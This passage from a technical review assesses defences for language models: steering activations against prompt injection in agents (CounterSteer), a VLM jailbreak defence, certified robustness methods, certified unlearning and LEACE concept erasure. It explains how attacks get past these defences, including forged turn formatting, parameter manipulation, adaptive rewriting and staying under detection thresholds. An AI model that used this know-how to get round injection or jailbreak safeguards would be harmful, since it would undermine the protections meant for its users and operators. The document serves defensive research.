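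The fourth step tests whether the direction causes the model to follow injections. To pass, subtracting the direction must make the model follow them less often, adding it must make the model follow them more often, and the model must still do its normal work in both cases. A direction can track a decision without influencing it. For example, one candidate separated attacks cleanly, but attack success was about 30% with or without the edit.

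The requirement that adding the direction increases obedience is especially useful. Almost any large disturbance can reduce attack success by making the model worse at everything, but it is unlikely to make the model follow injections more reliably. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%. Gemma-4-31B could be tested only for a decrease in obedience, because it already obeyed every injection in that test.

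In the last step, Russinovich refits the chosen direction on all the examples and searches for layers and a strength that block attacks without stopping the agent from acting.

A direction that works on one model may do nothing on another. For gpt-oss-20b, the final vector includes a second direction that represents whether text comes from the user or from a tool. Steering along this role direction alone changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B. *Steering Role Confusion* (2026) is a blog post about the same kind of representation. A comment on it mentions five people who reported that steering this representation did not work, though all five had tried only one experiment.

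### The edit and where it applies

At each chosen layer, CounterSteer replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{h - \alpha\sigma d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma d \rVert}.$$

Here $d$ is the unit direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fitting data along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The fraction has length one, so multiplying it by $\lVert h \rVert$ restores the original length, and the edit only turns the activation away from $d$. In the earlier example, $h$ = (2, 1, 3) and $d$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with $\alpha\sigma$ = 2. Subtraction gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has length 3.16 instead of the original 3.74, and rescaling turns this into (0.95, −0.71, 3.55).

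The edit acts at three layers, on every token of tool output, as the model reads it. It doesn't act on the developer's instructions, the user's request or the model's own words, although the model draws on the edited activations when it writes. Without tool output, the model's replies are the same as the unedited model's. The operator needs access to the activations and needs to know which tokens came from tools, so a customer who rents a model through an ordinary interface can't use the method.

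The rescaling suggests that an attacker could weaken the defence with text that produces longer activations, because a fixed subtraction turns a longer activation less. In one test, a change equivalent to a 25% increase in length raised attack success from 9.6% to 59.6%. But Russinovich designed 14 kinds of text to lengthen activations, and the best lengthened those of the planted instruction by only 0.6%.

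### Results on five models

The single-turn tests in this table placed instructions in web pages or records returned by tools. AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which agents carry out multi-step tasks such as handling email or paying bills. The last column gives performance on harmless AgentDojo tasks as a share of the undefended model's.

| Model | Single-turn attack success, undefended | Defended | AgentDojo attack success, undefended | Defended | Harmless tasks |
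|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% | 0–13.5% | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% | 0–17.3% | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% | 0–3.8% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% | 1.9% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The single-turn figures come from examples that Russinovich kept out of the fitting and tested only once. This precaution mattered because an alternative version of the defence had beaten the chosen one in every comparison during development, but on the final test of one attack type it let through 16.7% of attacks, compared with 4.2% for the chosen version.

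Rival defences tended to block fewer attacks or to harm the agent's performance. In a separate comparison on gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer let 9.1% of attacks succeed and kept 90.6% of performance on harmless tasks. The PIGuard filter let only 1.1% succeed, but performance on harmless tasks fell to 58.2% because it deleted so much legitimate material. Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text, kept 92.5% of performance but let 42% of attacks succeed.

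CounterSteer helped less against multi-turn attacks on GLM-4.5-Air, reducing their success rate from 94.8% to 78.1%.

### Attacks designed for the defence

AutoDojo, an automated attacker, rewrites injections over six rounds while testing them on the defended agent. It succeeded 67.3% of the time against undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% against the defended version. On Qwen3-30B the rate fell from 73.0% to 18.8%, but on Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%. Against defended gpt-oss-20b, the attacker's starting texts alone succeeded 14.7% of the time, so six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 percentage points.

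AGRI, a rival defence that adds a warning to the model's reasoning when a detector fires, did slightly better than CounterSteer against AutoDojo on gpt-oss-20b, at 14.3%. On Qwen3-30B it did much worse, at 41.1%. Often the detector fired but the model followed the injection despite the warning. An attack can therefore defeat this kind of defence without fooling the detector.

The gradient attacks that used the exact vector compromised 2 of 52 episodes, and with so few episodes the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. In another test, the attacker had to rebuild the vector from the published recipe. The copy was almost identical, but none of 12 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 of 12 on the undefended model. Keeping the vector secret therefore seems to add little protection.

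Russinovich also replayed attacks that people wrote for LLMail-Inject, a public contest to hijack an email agent. The contest received 461,640 submissions, and 2,018 distinct texts fully succeeded. None of these worked in 2,052 episodes against the defended gpt-oss-20b. Only 128 worked on the undefended model, because people had written them for other models, so the defense reduced successes from 128 to zero. Most of those 128 forged the formatting that marks a user's turn or a tool call, which is the kind of confusion CounterSteer targets.

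### What CounterSteer does not stop

An injection can try to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choosing, or it can leave the legitimate action in place and change a detail, such as the address on an email. CounterSteer handles the second kind, called parameter manipulation, much less well. Russinovich tried 24 wordings for each of 18 examples and counted an example as broken if any wording worked. For tool hijacking, the search broke 3 of the 18. These are the results for parameter manipulation:

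| Defence | Examples broken, of 18 | Share of all attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune, which removes parts of the model's stored state | 17 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model | 1 | 0.2% |

Under a stricter count that required the attacker's exact text to reach the tool, the search broke only 1 of the 18 examples protected by CounterSteer. SecAlign's advantage is somewhat uncertain because its training included the kinds of wording used in the search, and outside attackers have broken SecAlign with other prompts.

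The weakness probably arises because the model settles these details after it has read the planted text. A simple classifier trained on the activations over that text predicted whether the attack would succeed barely better than chance, but the same kind of classifier predicted success well once the model was writing the altered detail. In between, the model typically quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it. Steering the model's own tokens as it wrote them made no clear difference, with 4 successes in 65 compared with 5 without steering. For this type of attack, the model can therefore reach the behaviour without going through the bottleneck that CounterSteer edits.

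Delegated authority is a separate problem because, if a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a file that an attacker has changed, obeying them is arguably what the user asked for. In the main AgentDojo run on gpt-oss-20b, all 14 attacks that succeeded despite the defence were among the 36 cases of this kind, and the other 141 cases had none. On Qwen3-30B, however, five of the 13 successful attacks did not involve delegation. Russinovich drew the distinction after seeing the failures, but classified the cases from the users' requests alone and applied the same rule to the undefended model. He treats delegated authority as outside the defence's scope and leaves it to provenance systems, which track where each value came from.

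The edit also makes the model worse at reasoning about what it reads. It lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 81.0% to 70.2% on multiple-choice questions that Russinovich presented as tool output. The model's score for following detailed instructions fell from 67.2% to 52.0%, while its performance on school arithmetic stayed the same. Random vectors of equal size reduced performance on harmless agent tasks at least as much as the chosen vector did, so the loss seems to come largely from the size of the edit. A more precise direction might therefore not reduce the loss much.

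### A projection for models that read images

Further support comes from vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text and often answer harmful requests that include a picture when they would refuse the same requests as text alone. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models still detect the harm but fail to refuse. As evidence, it reports that many of the harmful replies include safety warnings, and that the activations behind these replies differ from those for both harmless requests and refusals.

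Their defence, JRS-Rem, uses the unit direction $d$ from the average activation of refused requests to that of successful jailbreaks. It runs the model with and without the picture, and measures how far the picture moves the activation along $d$:

$$s = (h - h_{\text{text}}) \cdot d, \qquad \hat{h} = h - s\,d.$$

Because $d$ has length one, $\hat{h} \cdot d = h_{\text{text}} \cdot d$. The edited activation therefore has the same component along $d$ as it would without the picture, but keeps everything else the picture contributed. If the picture showed a street sign, for instance, the model could still read it.

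Removing $d$ and adding it had opposite effects on attack success, which supports a causal role for $d$. On one set of harmful requests with pictures, the edit reduced the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equal amount along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Adding $d$ to requests that the model had refused turned 68–80% of them into jailbreaks, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. The defence also carried over to harms not used in the fitting. A direction fitted only on animal cruelty cut attack success on requests about violence from 92.0% to 14.7%.

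JRS-Rem acts only when $s$ is more than 0.2 times the length of the total shift, which leaves most harmless pictures alone. With the threshold at zero, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 64.0% to 59.3%. But an attacker could try to stay below the threshold so that the defence doesn't act. Wei and colleagues tested this by optimising a patch on the picture with full knowledge of the defence, including a penalty for crossing the threshold. On 100 examples, an attack that ignored the defence succeeded 79% of the time against the undefended model and 12% against the defended one. Three versions of the attack designed for the defence succeeded 6%, 12% and 14% of the time.

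### How hard the attackers tried

Wei and colleagues, like Russinovich, attacked their own defence, but the gradient attacks in both studies look like poor tests because they did no better than ordinary attacks on undefended models. On undefended gpt-oss-20b, the text optimised against CounterSteer succeeded in 22 of 52 episodes, compared with 26 for the plain injection. On undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B, the patch succeeded 79% of the time, while unpatched pictures of the same kind had succeeded 84.9% of the time on the larger set. AutoDojo and the search over wordings are better tests of CounterSteer, and they also found more ways past it.

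Several obvious attacks remain untried. Russinovich did not test text written to have a small component along the steering direction, or run AutoDojo for more than six rounds. No adaptive attack was run on Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.5-Air. The adaptive test of JRS-Rem covered only one model, an older one with 7 billion parameters.

The attackers also had limited access. CounterSteer's attacker controls only what the agent retrieves, whereas someone trying to jailbreak a model often has more control. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared other steering defences on seven models and found that those acting on the prompt missed attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the reply. CounterSteer's success against an attacker who cannot do this may not carry over to jailbreaks. JRS-Rem does face a malicious user, but it corrects only the shift that a picture causes,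 so it offers no protection against text-only jailbreaks.

CounterSteer dates from September 2026, and no outside group appears to have published an attack on it yet. An independent team could start with mildly worded parameter manipulation, where the developer's own search succeeded in 13 of 18 cases.

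## The view that only proofs should count

People who think only proofs should count would not be satisfied by any number of failed attacks on CounterSteer. Even if an outside team spent a year attacking it and found nothing, a better team could break it the next year. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call this pattern a cat-and-mouse game in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and offer instead a guarantee that holds for every attack up to a certain size.

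A certificate guarantees that none of the attacks it covers will succeed. For example, if someone has proved that no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get a harmful request past a filter, even a cleverer search won't find one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ suffixes of that length, too many to check one by one. Certified defences instead make their decisions in a way that limits the effect any such attack can have.

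### Randomized smoothing for images

By 2019 researchers could verify some neural networks exactly, but only up to about 100,000 activations, far too few for a modern image classifier. Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, lets an ordinary classifier $f$ label them, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\left[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

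An attacker who changes the picture by a small amount $\delta$ only shifts the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees of this kind, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest one possible. With two classes, if the winning label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes, it stays the winner for every change shorter than

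$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, $R$ is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With 99% of the votes it is 1.16.

The proof considers the worst case among all classifiers that give the winning label a share $p_A$ of the votes. When the centre moves by $\delta$, the label's share falls most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share is then $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $\lVert\delta\rVert$ reaches $R$. The proof makes no assumption about how $f$ works, so it applies to a network of any size. The radius $R$ cannot be increased without further assumptions, because for any longer change some classifier with the same $p_A$ would fail.

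The guarantees were modest. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A change of length 1.0 could alter 100 pixels by about a tenth of their range. Larger radii need more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%. A computer has to estimate the vote share from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a high probability, which the designer chooses.

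### Erase-and-check

This kind of noise has no direct equivalent in text, because a point halfway between two words is usually not a word. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, delete tokens instead. Their defence, erase-and-check, rejects a prompt if a safety filter flags the whole prompt or any version with up to $d$ tokens removed from the end. If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$, one of those versions is $P$ itself, so the attack fails whenever the filter flags $P$. In an example from the paper, the attacker adds six words and the defence erases up to ten, so the sixth shortened version is the original request.

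The same reasoning works for a filter that sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt. If $\alpha$ is the suffix and $|\alpha|$ its length, then

$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check flags } P+\alpha] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{filter flags } P] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d.$$

The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on bare requests, which researchers can measure without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues used 520 harmful requests from a public collection called AdvBench. Llama 2, an older chat model instructed to act as the filter, caught 92% of them. DistilBERT, a small model trained for the task, caught all 120 requests held back from its training. An optimised suffix of only 12 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero when the filter was used on its own, so the improvement comes entirely from checking the shortened versions.

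The 100% figure probably overstates the filter's accuracy. The training and test requests came from the same collection, and ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts on subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie, so they were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. A perfect score on 120 requests is also compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%.

Erase-and-check rejects a prompt on a single flag, whereas randomized smoothing takes a majority vote. A single flag suits this problem because jailbreakers want harmful requests to look safe and have no reason to make safe ones look harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could certify suffixes of at most $d/2$ tokens. However, each extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If each version of a harmless prompt had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 21 checks would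 block 19% of harmless prompts. The measured losses were much smaller. With up to 20 tokens erased, 97% of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, whose training included shortened harmless prompts.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The last column of this table assumes a prompt of 100 tokens, including up to 20 from the attacker.

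| Position of the added tokens | Filter calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d + 1$ | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about $nd$ | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | grows as $n^d$ | more than $10^{20}$ |

With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens and 28 seconds for six. The test prompts averaged about 14 tokens. An agent that reads a web page of 10,000 tokens would need about 200,000 filter calls to rule out one inserted 20-token block.

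Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts. This caught more than 90% of the attacks they ran, but the certificate no longer holds, because the system may skip the version that is the original request.

### Voting on fragments of a prompt

Scattered changes need a different method. Levine and Feizi (2019) developed one in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* for attackers who change a few pixels of an image by any amount. Applied to text, the method keeps $k$ of the prompt's $n$ tokens at random, hides the rest, and uses a classifier to label the fragment as harmful or harmless. It repeats this many times and takes the majority label.

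Suppose that the attacker replaces $r$ tokens. A fragment that contains none of them is identical to a fragment of the clean prompt, so the classifier votes as it would have done without the attack. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible fragments, and $\binom{n-r}{k}$ of them avoid all the changed tokens. The chance that a random fragment includes at least one is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

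In the worst case, every fragment with a changed token used to vote correctly and now votes for the attacker. The correct share of the vote then falls from $p$ to $p - \Delta$. The correct answer keeps its majority if $p - \Delta$ is above one half, which gives the condition

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Take a prompt of 100 tokens and fragments of 10. With five changed tokens, the chance of avoiding all of them is

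$$\frac{90 \times 89 \times 88 \times 87 \times 86}{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96} \approx 0.584,$$

so the clean vote share has to exceed 0.5 + 0.416 = 0.916. These are the requirements for other numbers of changed tokens, ignoring sampling error:

| Changed tokens | Chance that a fragment avoids them all | Clean vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | above 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.727 | above 0.773 |
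| 5 | 0.584 | above 0.916 |
| 6 | 0.522 | above 0.978 |
| 7 | 0.467 | above 1.033 (impossible) |

The guarantee cannot cover seven changed tokens, even if every fragment of the clean prompt votes correctly. A system that estimates the vote share from a sample has to use a cautious lower estimate, which makes the condition for a guarantee harder to meet.

For a single changed token, the condition reduces to $p > 1/2 + k/n$. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, $k$ must be less than half of $n$, so a defence that shows its classifier half of the prompt or more cannot certify anything this way. But smaller fragments are harder to classify, because ten words from a hundred may not reveal what someone is asking for. Levine and Feizi saw this trade-off on handwritten digits of 784 pixels. With 5 pixels visible, the system recognised about 32% of the digits. With 45 visible, it recognised about 97%, and the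 median certificate covered 8 changed pixels.

Later work tried to make the fragments easier to read. According to *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), researchers first replaced the hidden words with a mask symbol and then had language models fill the gaps. *CluCERT* uses synonyms of the hidden words, which is faster. However, Levine and Feizi's proof requires that a fragment contain no trace of the tokens it hides, and a synonym of a word the attacker planted carries such a trace. Wang and colleagues multiply $\Delta$ by a stability factor between 0 and 1, so their guarantee depends on how well they can justify that factor.

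Representation-level fixes can still be useful to someone who insists on proofs, because the ablation proof, like the one for images, places no restrictions on the classifier. A model with an internal safety edit could do the voting. If the edit made the model recognise harmful fragments more reliably, $p$ would rise, and the system might be able to certify robustness to more changed tokens.

### A certificate with a mistake in it

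*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) applied token ablation to Llama-3-8B, an open chat model. The method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, hides tokens only in the user's part of the prompt and always keeps the developer's instructions and formatting. It blocks the model's attention to the hidden tokens instead of deleting them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on prompts with missing tokens so it could judge a request from a fragment.

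When the method kept 70% of the user's tokens, it reduced the success rate of a gradient attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. The success rates of two other standard attacks fell from 68.9% to 0.8% and from 72.1% to 1.5%. Benign utility, the score on harmless tasks, was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model. SmoothLLM, a related defence that alters characters at random, let 3.5% of the gradient attacks succeed and had a utility of 74.3%.

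The paper also reports that this setting certifies an average of 14.6 changed tokens, but that does not follow from its proof. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a fragment avoids all the changed tokens, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ the vote shares of the winning and losing answers. The theorem and the last line of its proof give different conditions:

$$p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho \;\;\text{(theorem)}, \qquad p_A - p_B > 2(1-\rho) \;\;\text{(proof)}.$$

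The condition in the proof is correct, and with two possible answers it is the same as Levine and Feizi's. If the system keeps 70% of the tokens and the attacker changes one, $\rho$ is 0.3 and the winning margin would have to exceed 1.4. The method certifies nothing at this setting because no margin can exceed 1.

Keeping fewer tokens helps only a little. If the method kept 10% of them, the correct condition would allow at most six changed tokens, whatever the length of the prompt, but the paper reports a median of 28. With 10% kept, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 34.2%, about half its accuracy when it could read most of the prompt.

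The drop from 84.2% to 1.2% is a real measurement, but people who hold this view distrust that kind of evidence. Cheng and colleagues describe no attack designed to beat their defence. The utility figure is also uncertain, because they say they measure utility with MMLU but elsewhere report an MMLU accuracy of 67.9% for the same setting.

A published proof therefore needs checking as much as a published attack result does. Checking the proof is much easier, though, since anyone can find this mistake by comparing two lines of algebra, whereas refuting an empirical claim can take months of work on a new attack. Readers also have to check what a guarantee assumes. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove that a majority vote will nearly always refuse an attack if each altered copy of the prompt has a high enough chance of refusal.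 The guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds a prompt whose altered copies have a lower chance of refusal.

### Certified unlearning

All these certificates protect a system that its operator controls. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filter or the vote. Other proofs concern the model itself, including results on linear erasure and on the speed of relearning. Certified unlearning is another example, and it guarantees something about a model's weights after a developer removes the influence of certain training data.

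The idea comes from privacy law. If a person asks a company to delete their data, a model trained on it may still contain traces. Retraining without the data removes them, but it is expensive, so researchers look for a cheaper procedure with nearly the same result. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define "nearly the same" as follows. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. $\bar{A}$ is a reference procedure that never sees $D_f$. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every set $O$ of possible models,

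$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\bar{A}(D \setminus D_f) \in O] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that set how strict the guarantee is.

The set $O$ can stand for any test an observer might run, such as whether the model is unusually confident about one person's record. With $\varepsilon$ = 1 and $\delta$ = 0.00001, if 1% of reference models pass a test, at most about 2.7% of unlearned models pass it. If both numbers were zero, no test could tell the two kinds of model apart.

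Koloskova and colleagues achieve this with noisy fine-tuning. They first shrink the vector of all the weights, if necessary, to a maximum length $C_0$. They then train on the retained data, with a limit on the size of each gradient and random noise in every step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\left(\Pi_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda x_t\right) + \xi_{t+1}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ the gradient on the retained data, $\gamma$ the step size and $\xi$ the noise. $\Pi_{C_1}$ shortens the gradient to length $C_1$ if it is longer, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly each step pulls the weights towards zero.

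We can see why this works by comparing two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original model and the other from a model that never saw the forgotten data. After the initial shrinking, the two models are at most $2C_0$ apart. Limiting the gradients restricts how far later steps can drive them apart, and the noise gradually hides the difference. After enough steps, nobody can reliably tell which starting point a model came from. Ordinary training on the retained data can then repair the model without weakening the guarantee, because it doesn't use the forgotten data.

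Unlike earlier certificates, this one does not need assumptions about the shape of the loss that real networks fail to meet. But the main tests used very small networks, with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the noisy phase cut accuracy to almost zero within 30 steps, and further training restored it. The network reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch. The advantage was smaller at 50% accuracy, which took 23 passes compared with 30.

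### The cost in accuracy

Larger networks may not recover. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to a small vision transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of ordinary training. The method adds noise to every weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. With a million weights, that length is about 1,000 times the noise on a single weight, and the noise overwhelms the gradient.

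Dolgova and Stich also argue that a certificate of this kind cannot offer both good accuracy and a large saving in time. The guarantee holds for any starting point, including a network with random weights. If a few noisy steps from the trained model $\hat{x}$ usually produced an accurate network, the same steps from a random network $x_{\text{init}}$ would have to do so too:

$$\Pr[U(x_{\text{init}}) \text{ is inaccurate}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(\hat{x}) \text{ is inaccurate}] + 2\delta.$$

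Those few steps would then quickly train a network from scratch, which contradicts the assumption that retraining is slow. The argument applies to any method that fixes the number of steps in advance and protects every possible starting point.

Dolgova and Stich add noise to one block of weights at a time and drop the requirement that the guarantee hold for every starting point. Instead, they estimate how far apart the original and retrained models are likely to be. When they made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget one of its ten categories, it kept 83.4% accuracy on the test pictures, compared with 86.1% after retraining, and the procedure took less than a minute instead of 46 minutes. However, the certificate depends on the estimate, which they base on ten pairs of training runs. Ten pairs give little information about distances that occur once in a thousand runs.

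### Auditing the guarantees

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) tested whether unlearning methods meet such guarantees. The researchers trained models on a random half of a set of candidate batches, made the models forget those batches, and tried to guess from the resulting models which batches had been used. If unlearning works well, the guesses should be right about half the time. The more often they are right, the larger $\varepsilon$ must be, so the audit gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence.

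The certified methods, including a variant of noisy fine-tuning, had small bounds, often close to zero, while methods without a proof often had bounds in the tens. Continuing to train on the retained data, in the hope that the network would forget the rest, gave a bound of 81.5 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. At that level the definition allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{81.5}$, which provides no protection.

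The method with the highest bound, 142.5, has a proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which has a single valley. A neural network's loss has many, so the proof, though valid, did not apply to the network in the test.

A low bound is much weaker evidence than a high one, because it may only mean that the auditors guessed badly. The audit gave a bound near zero even when noisy fine-tuning's target $\varepsilon$ was 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. One method with no proof also scored just 0.17 on a collection of Shakespeare's text. Because the audit can refute a claim of unlearning but cannot confirm one, the case for the certified methods still rests on their proofs. Two of the three auditors had also helped to develop noisy fine-tuning.

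### Forgetting data is different from losing an ability

Even a perfect certificate of unlearning would not show that a model lacks a harmful ability. It guarantees only that the model resembles one trained on everything except the forgotten data. If training on the remaining data produces the same ability, both models will have it.

In that case the certificate is evidence that the ability remains. If only 1% of reference models lack the ability, then with $\varepsilon$ = 1 and $\delta$ = 0.00001, at most 2.7% of unlearned models can lack it, so at least 97% still have it.

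Sarmasarkar and colleagues included methods without proofs in their audit. When they chose the forgotten CIFAR-100 pictures at random, networks treated with these methods still classified about 59% of them correctly, compared with about 54% of test pictures the networks had never seen. The networks had learned most of this ability from other, similar pictures. When the forgotten pictures came largely from categories of their own, accuracy on them fell to about 2.5%.

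A dangerous ability in a language model is likely to resemble the random case. Knowledge that helps someone make a weapon may be spread across textbooks, research papers and forum posts, much of it in documents with legitimate uses. A developer using certified unlearning would have to find all the training data that contributes to the ability, and would lose whatever else that data teaches. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their goal from concept unlearning, which tries to remove a whole subject from a model, often by changing its internal representations and usually without a formal guarantee. Unlearning by misdirection, the representation-level fix that scrambles activations on hazardous subjects, has this broader aim, which a certificate about deleted data does not cover.

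## Does the unwanted behaviour run only through the directions that are edited?

Certified unlearning does not depend on how a model represents what it knows, but *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves a result about representations themselves. It shows how to edit activations so that linear classifiers can no longer use them to predict a chosen concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes. This bears on the argument that an unwanted behaviour has to pass through a bottleneck, because the edit blocks the behaviour only if the model has to read the concept linearly. If the model can read the concept in some other way, the behaviour may survive even though the edit worked as intended.

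### What LEACE proves

A linear classifier multiplies each entry of an activation by a fixed weight and bases its prediction on the sum. Suppose a concept $Z$ sorts the activations $X$ into groups. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every group } i.$$

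The result covers all convex losses, including those researchers normally use to train such classifiers. Equal means are enough because, with a convex loss, the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions. Replacing the classifier's outputs within each group with their average therefore cannot raise the expected loss. Because the classifier is linear, that average equals its output at the group's mean. If all the groups share a mean, every input now gets the same output, so the original classifier did no better than a constant guess.

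LEACE makes the means equal by applying

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ then picks out the directions that vary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no concept has at most one such direction.

Cruder edits, such as setting every activation to zero, would also make the means equal. Of the edits that do so by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. Suppose an activation has two entries, $x_1 = x_2 + z$ and $x_2$, where $x_2$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the concept $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so directional ablation sets the first entry to zero and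 leaves (0, $x_2$). LEACE subtracts only $z$ from the first entry and leaves ($x_2$, $x_2$). Both edits remove the linear information about $z$, but the mean squared change is 2 for ablation and 1 for LEACE.

Ordinary directional ablation therefore has the same guarantee as LEACE when its direction is exactly the difference between two group means at the layer it edits. The guarantee does not extend to a direction taken from one layer and removed at another, where the means may differ along a different direction. Belrose and colleagues cover a whole network by fitting a separate edit at each layer, starting from the first, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

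They tried this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The edits raised LLaMA-7B's error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This supports the view that models rely heavily on information they store along directions. But 1.73 is well below the 2.90 from guessing by token frequency alone, so the model was still using context.

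### What equal means leave out

Two groups can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the concept be their product, $z = x_1 x_2$. When $z$ is +1, the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When $z$ is −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), and the covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1, z) = \mathbb{E}[x_1 \cdot x_1 x_2] = \mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0,$$

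with the same result for $x_2$. LEACE changes nothing here, yet anyone who multiplies the two entries recovers the concept every time. A network with just two units can do it too:

$$z = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2) - 1.$$

Every layer of a transformer contains a far larger network than this, so later layers could in principle recover a concept that LEACE had hidden from every linear classifier. Belrose and colleagues claim only linear erasure. They note that earlier erasers built for one family of nonlinear classifiers did not work well against others. They also conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

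A linear score can also remain informative after the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that such a score can still rank one group above the other when their means are equal. Suppose the score is always 0 in one group, while in the other it is +1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the remaining 10%. Both means are 0, but if the groups are equally large, a cutoff at 0.5 classifies 95% of cases correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because classification accuracy is not a convex loss.

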